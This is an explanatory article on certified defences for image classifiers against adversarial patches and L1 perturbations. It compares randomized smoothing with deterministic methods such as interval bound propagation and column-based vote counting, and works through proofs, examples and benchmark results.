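# Deterministic certificates against adversarial patches and L1 perturbations, compared with randomized smoothing

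## Patch attacks, L1 attacks and what a robustness certificate says

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Research on certified robustness tries to prove that, for a given picture and a stated limit on the attacker, no permitted alteration changes the label. Randomized smoothing, a widely used method of this kind, relies on random sampling, so there is a small chance that a guarantee is false. For two kinds of attacker, researchers have found ways to make the guarantee certain by replacing the sampling with a complete count. One attacker pastes a patch over part of the picture, and the other (the L1 attacker) can change the pixel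 values by a limited total amount.

### The two attackers

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network VGG16 classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the network returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. They made the sticker by using gradient descent to adjust its pixels, raising the average probability of "toaster" over many images and over random positions, sizes and rotations. An attacker can therefore print a design that someone else has published and use it without knowing the scene.

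A small patch can fool a classifier if the attacker tailors it to a single image. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite an attack that reduces accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The patch is a square of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area.

The formal version of a patch attack is short. The attacker chooses one region of limited size, anywhere in the image, and writes arbitrary values into it. Everything outside stays as it was. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, write the attacked image as

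r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′

where x is the original, x′ is any other image, r is a grid holding 0 inside the patch and 1 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The region is usually a square of m by m pixels. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since an attacker may leave some of the square alone, and a guarantee against the square therefore covers every shape that fits inside it.

An L1 attacker may change any pixel in the image, but the L1 norm of the perturbation, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, must stay within a bound called the radius. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) also requires the altered values to remain valid pixel values between 0 and 1. This requirement affects how the attacker should distribute the changes. Suppose the attacker approximates the network by a linear function. Without the range limit, the best attack changes only the single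 value to which the network is most sensitive. With the limit, that value soon reaches 0 or 1, and the attacker moves on to the next most sensitive one.

A randomly chosen pixel value can move half a unit in the desired direction on average, so an attack with budget ε changes roughly 2ε values. Croce and Hein usually test at a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, which means about 24 altered values out of 3,072. Earlier attacks handled the range limit only approximately and missed some of the changes an attacker may make, so earlier work overestimated L1 robustness. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes attacks for all Lp norms with p of at least 1 that also keep values between 0 and 1.

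Measured in L1 distance, a patch attack can be much larger than an L1 attack with a budget of 12. With pixel values between 0 and 1, one unit of L1 budget can move one colour channel of one pixel across its full range. A 5-by-5 colour patch contains 25 × 3 = 75 values, so it can change the image by up to 75 units. (The maximum is lower on a mid-grey background, where no value can move by more than a half.) The 42-by-42 patch on ImageNet can change the image by up to 5,292 units. A budget of 12 is just enough to repaint a 2-by-2 block from black to white. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it shifts each value by about 0.004, roughly one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

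A guarantee for a small L1 radius leaves most patches uncovered. Patch guarantees offer no protection against faint changes over the whole image, because they assume that nothing outside one region changes. An L1 radius of 75 would cover every 5-by-5 patch, but also a vast number of scattered changes that no patch attacker can make, so much of that protection would be unnecessary for someone concerned only with stickers.

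### Why researchers wanted proofs

Early patch defences were heuristics based on what patches tend to look like. Digital watermarking masks dense areas where the classification loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Local gradient smoothing dims pixels in areas with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which are typical of patches.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested both defences on ImageNet with 42-by-42 patches. Local gradient smoothing kept accuracy at 78% and digital watermarking at 56% against an attack that ignored the defence. Accuracy was only 14% and 13% against an attack that took the defence into account. The adaptations were simple. For local gradient smoothing, the attackers included the dimming step in their gradient calculation. The masking step in digital watermarking has no useful derivative, so they treated it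 as if it did nothing when computing gradients. These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, which makes them weaker than the attacker defined above.

Later heuristic defences have a mixed record. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences for networks that locate objects in a scene, and found that attacks adapted to the defence still got past many of them, although one defence, PAD, held up well. *IAP* (2025) reports a barely visible patch that evades all six defences it was tested against. PAD's result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that when an attack on an empirical defence fails, one can conclude only that this particular attack failed.

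A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack within a stated bound changes the classifier's answer. Because the proof covers every permitted alteration, it doesn't matter how the attacker finds one. Xiang and colleagues stress that it holds even against an attacker who fully knows the defence and the model. The proof does not extend beyond the bound, so a certificate for one 5-by-5 patch gives no guarantee against a 6-by-6 patch, or against two 5-by-5 patches in different places.

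Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong on nearby images. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, and a simple linear classifier is easy to certify but may have such small margins that the certificates are useless.

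For this reason, papers in the field report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and that also carry a certificate for the stated attack. For example, one of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers has a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 in the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The remaining 18% of images are labeled correctly but have no certificate at that radius, though some of them may well be safe. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack, and its accuracy against any actual attack is an upper limit.

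### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Proving anything about a large network directly is very difficult. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by changing the object of the proof. It starts from an ordinary trained network, the base classifier, and builds a second classifier on top of it by voting. In the version by Cohen and colleagues, one adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on the noisy copy, and asks which class would come out most often if one did this forever. That class is the answer of the smoothed classifier. Since nobody can draw noise forever, the practical procedure works with samples:

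1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent label, A, as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger batch (100,000) and count the copies that the base classifier labels A.
3. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound p on the true share of A. The procedure chooses p so that it exceeds the true share with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
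4. If p is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return A together with the certified L2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Step 2 uses a separate batch to avoid a biased estimate. If we used the same copies both to pick the winning class and to measure its share, a class that won by chance would appear to have a larger share than it does.

If σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as A, the lower bound p is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.14. Within an L2 radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value by its full range, or a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255 each. The second perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1 but an L1 norm of about 31.

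Where does the formula for the radius come from? Take an attacker who shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the question is how many votes A can lose. All that we know about the base classifier is that it labels at least a share p of the original cloud as A. So consider every classifier consistent with that fact and look for the one that does worst on the shifted cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that it is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this worst case the share of A falls to

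Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

and this stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Nothing in the argument depends on how the base classifier works inside, so it can be as large as one likes. It does have to recognize noisy images, however, or p will be too low for a useful radius, and practitioners therefore usually train it on noisy images too.

The failure probability α is the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate. The randomness comes from the noise samples, not from the choice of image. For any one image, there is a risk of at most 0.1% that an unlucky batch of samples pushes p above the true share and produces a radius that is too large.

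Randomized smoothing abstains on some inputs to keep that risk under control. It also abstains when a user wants only a label and no radius, because the sampled votes for the two leading classes may be too close to separate. On ImageNet, with σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000. They point out that an attacker can force frequent abstentions, even inside the certified radius, by designing a perturbation that keeps the vote close to a tie.

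The standard procedure has changed little since. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that needs less computation, but still describes the standard procedure as a small pilot batch followed by 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input.

### Certificates as a limit on sensitivity

There is another way to arrive at a radius, and it is the more useful one for L1 attacks. Suppose that each class has a score and that no score changes by more than c for each unit of distance that the input moves. Mathematicians call such a function c-Lipschitz. Let d be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, give the resulting rule: the answer cannot change at any distance below

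d / (2c).

This holds because a perturbation smaller than d/(2c) can lower the top score by less than d/2 and raise any other score by less than d/2, so the top score stays the highest. For example, with a gap d of 0.6 and a sensitivity c of 0.05 per unit, no perturbation smaller than 6 units can change the answer.

Smoothing fits this rule if we treat the average vote for each class as its score. Levine and Feizi restate an earlier result that if the noise for each pixel value is drawn independently and uniformly between −λ and λ, each score changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of L1 distance. Putting c = 1/(2λ) into the rule gives a radius of λd. If λ is 2 and the top two classes have average votes of 0.8 and 0.1, the L1 radius is 1.4.

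That calculation requires knowing the vote shares. Sampling gives only a lower bound p on the winner's share, and the usual shortcut is to assume that a single rival holds the remaining 1 − p, so d becomes 2p − 1. A class that wins with 45% of the votes against 20% for its nearest rival then gets no certificate, although its true margin is 0.25.

A patch has no comparable notion of distance, since its pixels may change by any amount. One can instead limit the number of votes the patch can affect, and the same reasoning about margins then applies to whole votes.

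### What "deterministic" means

In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) define a deterministic method as one that always refuses a certificate when an attack exists. A probabilistic method refuses it with probability at least 1 − α. Randomized smoothing is probabilistic however many noisy copies of the input it samples, because α can shrink but never reaches zero.

Even a deterministic method may fail to certify an input whose classification no permitted attack can change. Li and colleagues call a method complete if this never happens. Complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, which in practice has limited it to small ones. The literature uses "exact" in two senses. Cohen and colleagues call a method exact when it is complete, whereas Levine and Feizi call a certificate exact when it holds with certainty. Deterministic smoothing is exact in the second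 sense. Its certificates are true, but the radius they certify may be smaller than the real one.

Researchers have taken three routes to deterministic certificates. The first is to bound the network's activations by starting from the range of values each pixel could take under attack and computing the possible range of every later quantity, layer by layer. Chiang and colleagues obtained the first patch certificates this way. The second is to limit the network's sensitivity by building it from layers whose Lipschitz constants are known. A single run of such a network gives both the label and, by the margin rule, the radius.

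The remaining approach keeps the voting of randomized smoothing but removes the randomness, by running the base classifier on every altered copy that the procedure could draw. The vote shares are then known exactly, so no confidence bound is needed. Whether this is feasible depends on the number of copies. Gaussian noise allows infinitely many, and even hiding pixels can allow far too many. Levine and Feizi mention a method for 28-by-28 images of digits that shows the base classifier 45 of the 784 pixels, which leaves about 4 × 10⁷³ possible selections. If the classifier instead sees one connected block of pixels, which may start at any pixel, there are only 784.

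## Voting over partly hidden images

Chiang and colleagues produced the first patch certificates in 2020, using interval bound propagation, which bounds activations layer by layer, rather than voting. The calculation starts with a fixed position for the patch. Pixels inside the patch could take any value, so each has a range from 0 to 1, while pixels outside it keep their actual values, so their ranges have zero width.

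Most layers compute weighted sums, and the rule for passing ranges through them is simple. If each input lies within a distance r of some midpoint c, and its weight is w, then the sum has

midpoint Σ w·c and half-width Σ |w|·r

Adding a constant to the sum moves the midpoint of the range but does not change its width. The functions between these layers usually never decrease, so applying them to the two ends of each range is enough. The last layer gives a range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that position can change the label. A certificate requires this to hold at every position, and a 5-by-5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image.

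The ranges are valid but usually too wide. Suppose two units in one layer both copy the same pixel value, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over the layers. Training the network on its own worst-case margins reduces it by pushing the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow.

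Chiang and colleagues would have needed about 15 days to compute the margins for all positions at every training step for their largest network. Using 20 randomly chosen positions at each step cut the time to 15.4 hours on one graphics processor. They still checked every position when issuing certificates, so the shortcut does not weaken the guarantee. For 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, this network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%. On MNIST, which contains 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits, smaller networks averaged 60.4% certified accuracy and 92.0% clean accuracy. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

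### Scattered pixels against a patch

Voting over partly hidden images began as a defence against a different attacker, who can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) proposed keeping only k pixels, chosen at random regardless of position, and hiding the rest. The base classifier labels 10,000 such copies, and the most frequent label is the final prediction.

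If none of the k retained pixels is among those the attacker altered, the ablated copy of the attacked image is identical to the ablated copy of the original, and the base classifier returns the same label for both. The vote share of a class can therefore change by at most Δ, the probability that a random selection includes at least one altered pixel. For an image of d pixels, of which the attacker alters ρ,

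Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of selections that miss every altered pixel. Because the vote shares come from samples, the procedure issues a certificate only if a lower confidence bound on the winner's share is above 0.5 + Δ. With 45 of the 784 pixels retained on MNIST, the smoothed classifier labeled 96.7% of test images correctly, and at least half of the images had certificates against 8 or more altered pixels.

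A 5-by-5 patch attack changes 25 pixels, so a certificate for any 25 altered pixels covers it. When Levine and Feizi tried this in their 2020 work on patches, the best certified accuracy was 13.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.6% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 result used 25 retained pixels out of 1,024. The formula then gives a Δ of about 0.46, so the winning class needs more than 96% of the votes. With 50 retained pixels, Δ rises to about 0.72, so even a unanimous vote is not enough, and the measured certified accuracy was zero.

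The trouble is that each scattered pixel is a separate chance of hitting the patch. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8-by-8 image that contains a 3-by-3 patch. Suppose we retain four pixels. If we scatter them, the first misses the patch with probability 55/64, the second then misses it with probability 54/63, and so on. All four miss with probability

55/64 × 54/63 × 53/62 × 52/61 ≈ 0.537

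so at least one of them falls inside the patch with probability 0.463. If we retain a single 2-by-2 block instead, the block overlaps the patch in 16 of its 64 possible positions, a probability of 0.25. The number of retained pixels is the same, but the attacker can influence barely half as many votes.

The advantage is larger on bigger images. For scattered pixels and a patch of side m, Δ is roughly k × m² divided by the number of pixels in the image, as long as Δ is small. For a block, Δ is always below four times the larger of k and m², divided by the same number.

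### Windows, hidden pixels and votes

Levine and Feizi's 2020 method keeps one connected window of the image and hides the rest. They tried two main window shapes. In block smoothing, the window is a square of s by s pixels that can start at any pixel, so an image of height h and width w has h × w windows. In column smoothing, the window is a vertical band s pixels wide that runs the full height of the image and can start at any column, which gives only w windows. A window that runs over the edge continues on the opposite side, so all windows are the same size.

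Suppose we want a 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image to affect at most a quarter of the votes. Each vote can then use at most 11 scattered pixels, a block 12 pixels wide (144 pixels), or a column 4 pixels wide (128 pixels). The pixels in a block or column are also next to each other, which presumably helps, since a network can recognize an edge or a texture much more easily in a strip of fur than in a dozen isolated dots.

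The base classifier must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi reuse an encoding from their 2019 method, which gives each greyscale pixel two numbers, its value v and the complement 1 − v. White becomes (1, 0), black (0, 1) and mid-grey (0.5, 0.5). A hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real shade can produce and which is equally far from black and white. Colour pixels get six numbers instead of three, so the only change to the network is a wider first layer.

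The exact encoding of hidden pixels seems to matter little. In the 2019 experiments with scattered pixels, Levine and Feizi also tried filling hidden pixels with the average grey of the training images. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the median certificate on MNIST went from 8 pixels to 7. It does matter whether the network can tell which pixels are real. A rival method by Lee and colleagues replaced the hidden pixels with random values, which look like any other pixel, and its median certificate on MNIST was only 4 pixels.

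The base classifier is an ordinary convolutional network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, trained only on ablated images. For each batch, the procedure picks one window position at random and hides everything outside that window in every image. There are no worst-case margins to compute, so training is much faster than with interval bounds, taking 2.5 hours instead of 15.4 for CIFAR-10 on the same model of graphics processor.

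In the simplest version, each window votes for the one class the network scores highest. Levine and Feizi instead give a vote to every class whose score reaches a threshold θ, which they set to 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Because the scores for a window are positive and add up to 1, at most three classes can reach 0.3. If none does, the window abstains.

Abstention makes a large difference on MNIST, where many windows contain only black background. If the base classifier must name a class for every window, these add votes that have little to do with the digit. With columns 2 pixels wide, forced voting gave a clean accuracy of 72.8% and a certified accuracy of 19.2% on the validation images. The threshold raised these to 96.8% and 53.2%. On CIFAR-10 the best certified accuracy rose only from 57.4% to 58.1%, probably because a strip of a natural photograph always contains some information.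 Levine and Feizi had hoped that voting for several classes would help when there are many classes and the correct one is often ranked second or third.

The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on every window, counts the votes and returns the class with the most. If two classes tie, it returns the one that comes first in the list of labels. The proof depends on this rule because the guarantee must also cover ties.

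### How large a lead the winner needs

The proof counts the windows that a patch can touch, then calculates how far those windows could shift the result.

Take column smoothing, and let the patch occupy columns i to i + m − 1. A window that starts at column x retains columns x to x + s − 1. The two overlap exactly when the window starts no later than the patch ends, and ends no earlier than the patch starts:

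x ≤ i + m − 1 and x + s − 1 ≥ i

The m + s − 1 starting columns that satisfy both conditions run from i − s + 1 to i + m − 1. If this range extends past the left edge of the image, it continues from the right edge because the windows wrap around, and the count stays the same.

For block smoothing, the same argument applies both horizontally and vertically. A block touches the patch only if it overlaps the patch in both directions, so (m + s − 1)² blocks touch it. The number of exposed windows, E, is therefore m + s − 1 for columns and (m + s − 1)² for blocks, regardless of where the patch is.

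Now let n(c) be the number of votes for the winning class c on the image as received, and n(c′) the number for some other class c′. The theorem states that no m-by-m patch can change the answer if, for every other class c′,

n(c) ≥ n(c′) + 2E + t

where t is 0 if c comes before c′ in the list of labels and 1 if it comes after.

To prove this, suppose an attacker adds a patch. All windows that miss the patch contain the same pixels as before, so their votes do not change. Each of the E exposed windows gives c either one vote or none, so c can lose at most E votes. For the same reason, c′ can gain at most E. The lead of c over c′ therefore shrinks by at most 2E and is still at least t. If c comes before c′ in the list, a lead of zero is enough, because c wins the tie. If c′ comes first, t is 1, so c is still strictly ahead. In both cases c′ cannot win, and since this holds for every c′, the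 answer remains c.

The proof allows a window to vote for any number of classes, as long as it gives each class at most one vote, so using a threshold does not invalidate the proof. The proof also does not depend on the network's internals. Unlike interval bounds, this method does not require checking each possible patch position, because E is the same for all of them.

For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's best setting was 32 windows of width 4. A 5-by-5 patch can affect 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so the winning class needs a lead of 16 votes for a certificate, or 17 if it would lose a tie. Suppose "dog" gets 25 votes and "cat" gets 7. In the worst case, all 8 affected windows voted for "dog" and the attacker switches them to "cat". "Dog" still wins by 17 to 15, so the image gets a certificate. If the vote had been 24 to 8, the same attack would produce a tie at 16. Ties go to the class listed first,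 and "cat" comes before "dog" in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so "cat" would win and there would be no certificate. At 23 to 9, the attacker could make "cat" win by 17 to 15, whatever the tie rule.

An attacker may not be able to achieve that worst case, because a single set of 25 pixel values would have to fool all eight windows at once, and some of these windows contain only one column of the patch. The rule still counts all eight as fooled.

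Column certificates also cover attacks larger than a square patch. The count of exposed columns depends only on the patch's width, so the certificate for a 5×5 patch also holds against an attacker who repaints five adjacent columns from top to bottom, which changes 160 pixels instead of 25. Someone concerned only with small stickers doesn't need this extra protection, and a finer count could give a stronger certificate for that case.

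The theorem applies whether the certified image is clean or already patched, which matters in deployment because nobody knows which kind has arrived. If the received image has a certificate, every image that differs from it by one m-by-m patch gets the same label. The clean original is one of those images, assuming the received image contains at most one patch of that size. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that voting methods can certify images that already contain a patch, whereas earlier defences based on masks could not once the patch had changed the network's label.

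The NeurIPS reviewers of Levine and Feizi's paper disagreed about whether this simplicity was a virtue. One dismissed both theorems as simple counting arguments and saw the exact count as merely a side effect of having few windows. Another thought the simplicity was perhaps a plus.

### Accuracy on three collections of images

Levine and Feizi chose the window width and the threshold on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. The table compares their results for column smoothing with those of Chiang and colleagues for interval bounds. Each entry gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

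| Images and patch size | Interval bounds | Column smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| MNIST, 5 by 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| ImageNet, 42 by 42 | no result | 13.9% (44.6%) |

On CIFAR-10, column smoothing nearly doubled certified accuracy and raised clean accuracy by 36 percentage points. The smoothed classifier labels about 26% of the images correctly but cannot certify them, so a better proof or base classifier could raise certified accuracy considerably.

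On MNIST, interval bounds did better, at 60.4% against 52.4%. The pattern is similar for attacks on scattered pixels. When Chiang and colleagues adapted their method to an attacker who may alter any 10 pixels, it certified 86.8% of MNIST images, against 29.2% for randomized ablation, but on CIFAR-10 it certified only 25.6%, against 45.0%. A plausible explanation is that interval bounds work best on small, simple networks, which are good enough for digits but not for photographs. Column voting is also poorly suited to digits. With columns 2 pixels wide, a 5-by-5 patch can affect 6 of the 28 windows, so the winning class needs a lead of 12 votes, and the windows to the left and right of the digit contribute little to that lead.

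No patch certificate for ImageNet existed before 2020, so 13.9% was progress, but it is a weak guarantee. The columns were 25 pixels wide, so a 42-by-42 patch can overlap 66 of them. The winning class therefore needs a lead of 132 votes, which is 59% of all windows on an image 224 pixels wide. The smoothed classifier also labeled only 44.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. One NeurIPS reviewer considered the method impractical for this reason.

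Levine and Feizi compare the 13.9% with the 14% accuracy that local gradient smoothing, a heuristic defence, kept under an adapted attack. Only the 13.9% holds for all attacks with one patch of that size, wherever it is placed. On unattacked images, the heuristic defence is much more accurate, at 71%.

#### Choosing the window

A wider window gives the base classifier more to work with but exposes more votes. For columns on the CIFAR-10 validation images, the trade-off looks like this:

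| Column width | Exposed windows (of 32) | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

The narrowest windows work surprisingly well. A network that receives only one column of 32 pixels at a time labels nearly three quarters of the images correctly by combining the votes from all 32 columns. At the other end of the range, a width of 11, certification requires a nearly unanimous vote, yet 45% of the images still qualify. Clean accuracy at that width is close to the 93% of an ordinary ResNet-18, so a user who cares mostly about unattacked images can choose a wider window and accept fewer certificates.

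The same trade-off is much steeper on MNIST, where widening the columns from 2 to 9 pixels raises clean accuracy from 96.8% to 98.8% but cuts certified accuracy from 53.2% to 8.2%. The base classifier trains on windows of one width, and a reviewer objected that finding a good width might require training a separate network for each candidate.

Columns gave higher certified accuracy than blocks on both datasets. The best results on the validation images were 53.2% for columns and 44.0% for blocks on MNIST, and 58.1% and 56.1% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi found that the base classifier was substantially more accurate on a column than on a block with slightly more pixels. Rows also cross the whole image but reached a certified accuracy of only 45.3%, so a column's good chance of meeting the digit somewhere does not seem enough to explain its advantage.

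On CIFAR-10 the comparison between columns and blocks is less clear. At the best setting for each, a patch can affect exactly a quarter of the votes. Blocks gave higher clean accuracy, 86.4% against 84.0%, but the correct class had the lead needed for a certificate, half the windows, on fewer images. Nobody seems to have predicted that columns would do better at certification, and a 2-point gap on 5,000 images is not a strong reason to prefer them.

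Speed is a better reason to prefer columns to blocks. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 blocks but only 32 columns. One set of runs yields both the label and the certificate, and on one graphics processor it took 0.17 seconds per image with blocks and 0.006 with columns. The difference grows with the size of the image. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) counts 50,176 blocks for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and describes the full vote as four orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary run of the network. Levine and Feizi did not attempt blocks on ImageNet, where even columns took about 2.5 processor-seconds per image.

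They also tested whether the base classifier would do better with several small windows from different parts of the image. To limit the number of combinations, they divided MNIST images into a fixed grid of 49 blocks, each 4 by 4 pixels, and kept two blocks at a time, which gives 1,176 possible pairs. A 5-by-5 patch always touches 4 of the 49 blocks, so it leaves 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 pairs untouched and exposes 186, or 16%. With a single 4-by-4 block, the exposure is 8%. Certified accuracy was 43.4% with two blocks, just below the best result for a single block. It was 39.2% with two columns and 53.2% with one.

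#### One network for many patch sizes

The patch size affects only the required lead, so the same votes from the same network can be used to check for guarantees against different patch sizes. A guarantee against a 7-by-7 patch requires a lead of 20, compared with 16 for a 5-by-5 patch. The vote of 25 to 7 would not meet the higher requirement, but 27 to 5 would. The rule can also be used to calculate the largest patch that each image's lead can withstand. With 32 windows of width 4, the limit is a patch 13 pixels wide. That patch would expose 16 windows, so the winner would need all 32 votes and a favourable tie rule.

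In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best window width for columns appeared to stay the same as the patch grew, and Levine and Feizi conclude that one trained network can defend against a broad range of patch sizes. On CIFAR-10, they report that certified accuracy remained high for patches up to 9 by 9 pixels, where the winning class must lead by 24 votes out of a possible 32. Interval bounds are less flexible about patch size because their training depends on it.

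### Attacks on the defence

A NeurIPS reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper asked what an actual attack would achieve. The usual attacks follow the gradient of the network's output, but a count of votes has no useful gradient because it stays constant under small changes and then jumps.

Levine and Feizi attacked a smooth substitute for the vote. They replaced each window's votes with the network's scores and averaged the scores over all windows, so that an attacker could lower the average step by step. After each step, they ran the real vote on the altered image and counted the attack as successful only if the vote gave the wrong answer. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using 80 random starting points per image, each with a randomly placed patch and 150 steps.

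The certified limit held, as the proof requires, and the smoothed classifier kept significantly more of its accuracy than an undefended network did. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is real robustness, because an attack on averaged scores may miss patches that would flip the vote.

Levine and Feizi also tested an attack that the method was not designed to stop, in which every pixel in the image may change slightly. This attack can affect all 32 windows, so the counting argument gives no guarantee. The strip-based classifier was less accurate than an undefended network under this attack, though they describe the effect as not dramatic. A patch certificate can therefore come with slightly worse resistance to other attacks.

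### How the 2020 results have aged

Other researchers soon improved on these figures. Levine and Feizi note in the published version that a tighter certificate had appeared since they first circulated the work. Others later replaced the convolutional base classifier with vision transformers. By 2025 the method was mainly an older baseline, and Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use it as one in *CertMask*. They treat PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image, as the state of the art and claim up to 13.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than it achieves.

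Loss of clean accuracy is still the standard complaint about voting over ablated images. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues cited it as the reason to look for a masking defence that can also certify images already containing a patch. On ImageNet, their defence certifies 35.1% of attacked images for patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 13.9%, which was for the much larger 42-by-42 patches used in 2020.

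## Tighter vote counting and better base classifiers

Levine and Feizi's column smoothing leaves many correctly labeled images without a certificate. Later researchers certified some of these images by counting the exposed votes more carefully, and a larger number by changing the network that produces the votes.

### Counting at each patch position

The simple rule asks for a lead of twice the number of exposed windows, because it assumes that the attacker can switch every one of them from the winning class to the runner-up. Some of those windows may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing there. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, therefore check each patch position separately. What an exposed window can cost the winner depends on how it votes now:

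- If it votes only for the winner, the lead can shrink by 2.
- If it votes for neither class, or for both, the lead can shrink by 1.
- If it votes only for the runner-up, the lead cannot shrink.

If a patch can affect 8 adjacent columns out of 32, and the vote is 23 for "dog" and 9 for "cat", the lead is 14. The simple rule requires a lead of 16, so it gives no certificate. But if every run of 8 adjacent columns contains at least two "cat" votes, the patch can switch at most six "dog" votes, and "dog" still wins by 17 to 15. If the nine "cat" columns were all next to each other, some run of 8 would contain only "dog" votes, and an attacker who switched all of them could make "cat" win by 17 to 15. The simple rule certifies neither image because it uses only the vote totals.

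In general, the answer c is safe if, for every patch position and every rival class c′,

n_out(c) − n_out(c′) > E

where n_out counts only the votes of windows that the patch misses, and E is the number it exposes. The votes on the left cannot change. At worst, every exposed window votes for c′ and not for c, which lowers the lead by E and still leaves it above zero. In the example the left side is 17 − 7 = 10, and E is 8.

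Apart from ties, every image that passes the simple rule also passes the finer one, but the gain is limited. If 22 of the 32 columns vote for the top class and ten vote for "cat", a run of 8 columns contains 2.5 "cat" votes on average, so some run contains two or fewer. An attacker who controls that run can switch six votes to "cat", which erases the lead of 12 and forces a tie. When all votes go to two classes, the simple rule therefore tolerates at most eight votes for the runner-up and the finer rule at most ten, both assuming that ties go to the top class.

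The measured gain is correspondingly modest. For the same networks on CIFAR-10, Metzen and Yatsura report about 3 percentage points more certified accuracy and no change in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.9%. The extra computation is negligible because a table of running totals gives the votes inside any rectangle from four stored numbers.

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies the same idea to groups of classifiers. For each patch position, its method, MajorCert, lists the labels that a patch there could make each classifier return. It certifies the prediction if the correct label keeps its majority in every combination of those labels. Suppose three classifiers vote and each is vulnerable at a different patch position. None could be certified alone, but the group can be, because a single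 patch can change only one of the three votes.

### Networks that see only small regions

Column smoothing runs the base classifier once per column. A convolutional network can produce a similar set of local votes in a single run, because it computes a grid of local features before averaging them into one answer. Each feature depends on a limited square of the image, its receptive field. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than a whole ImageNet input, so a small patch can influence most of the features. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which do not mix neighbouring positions. This shrinks the receptive field to 33, 17 or 9 pixels across.

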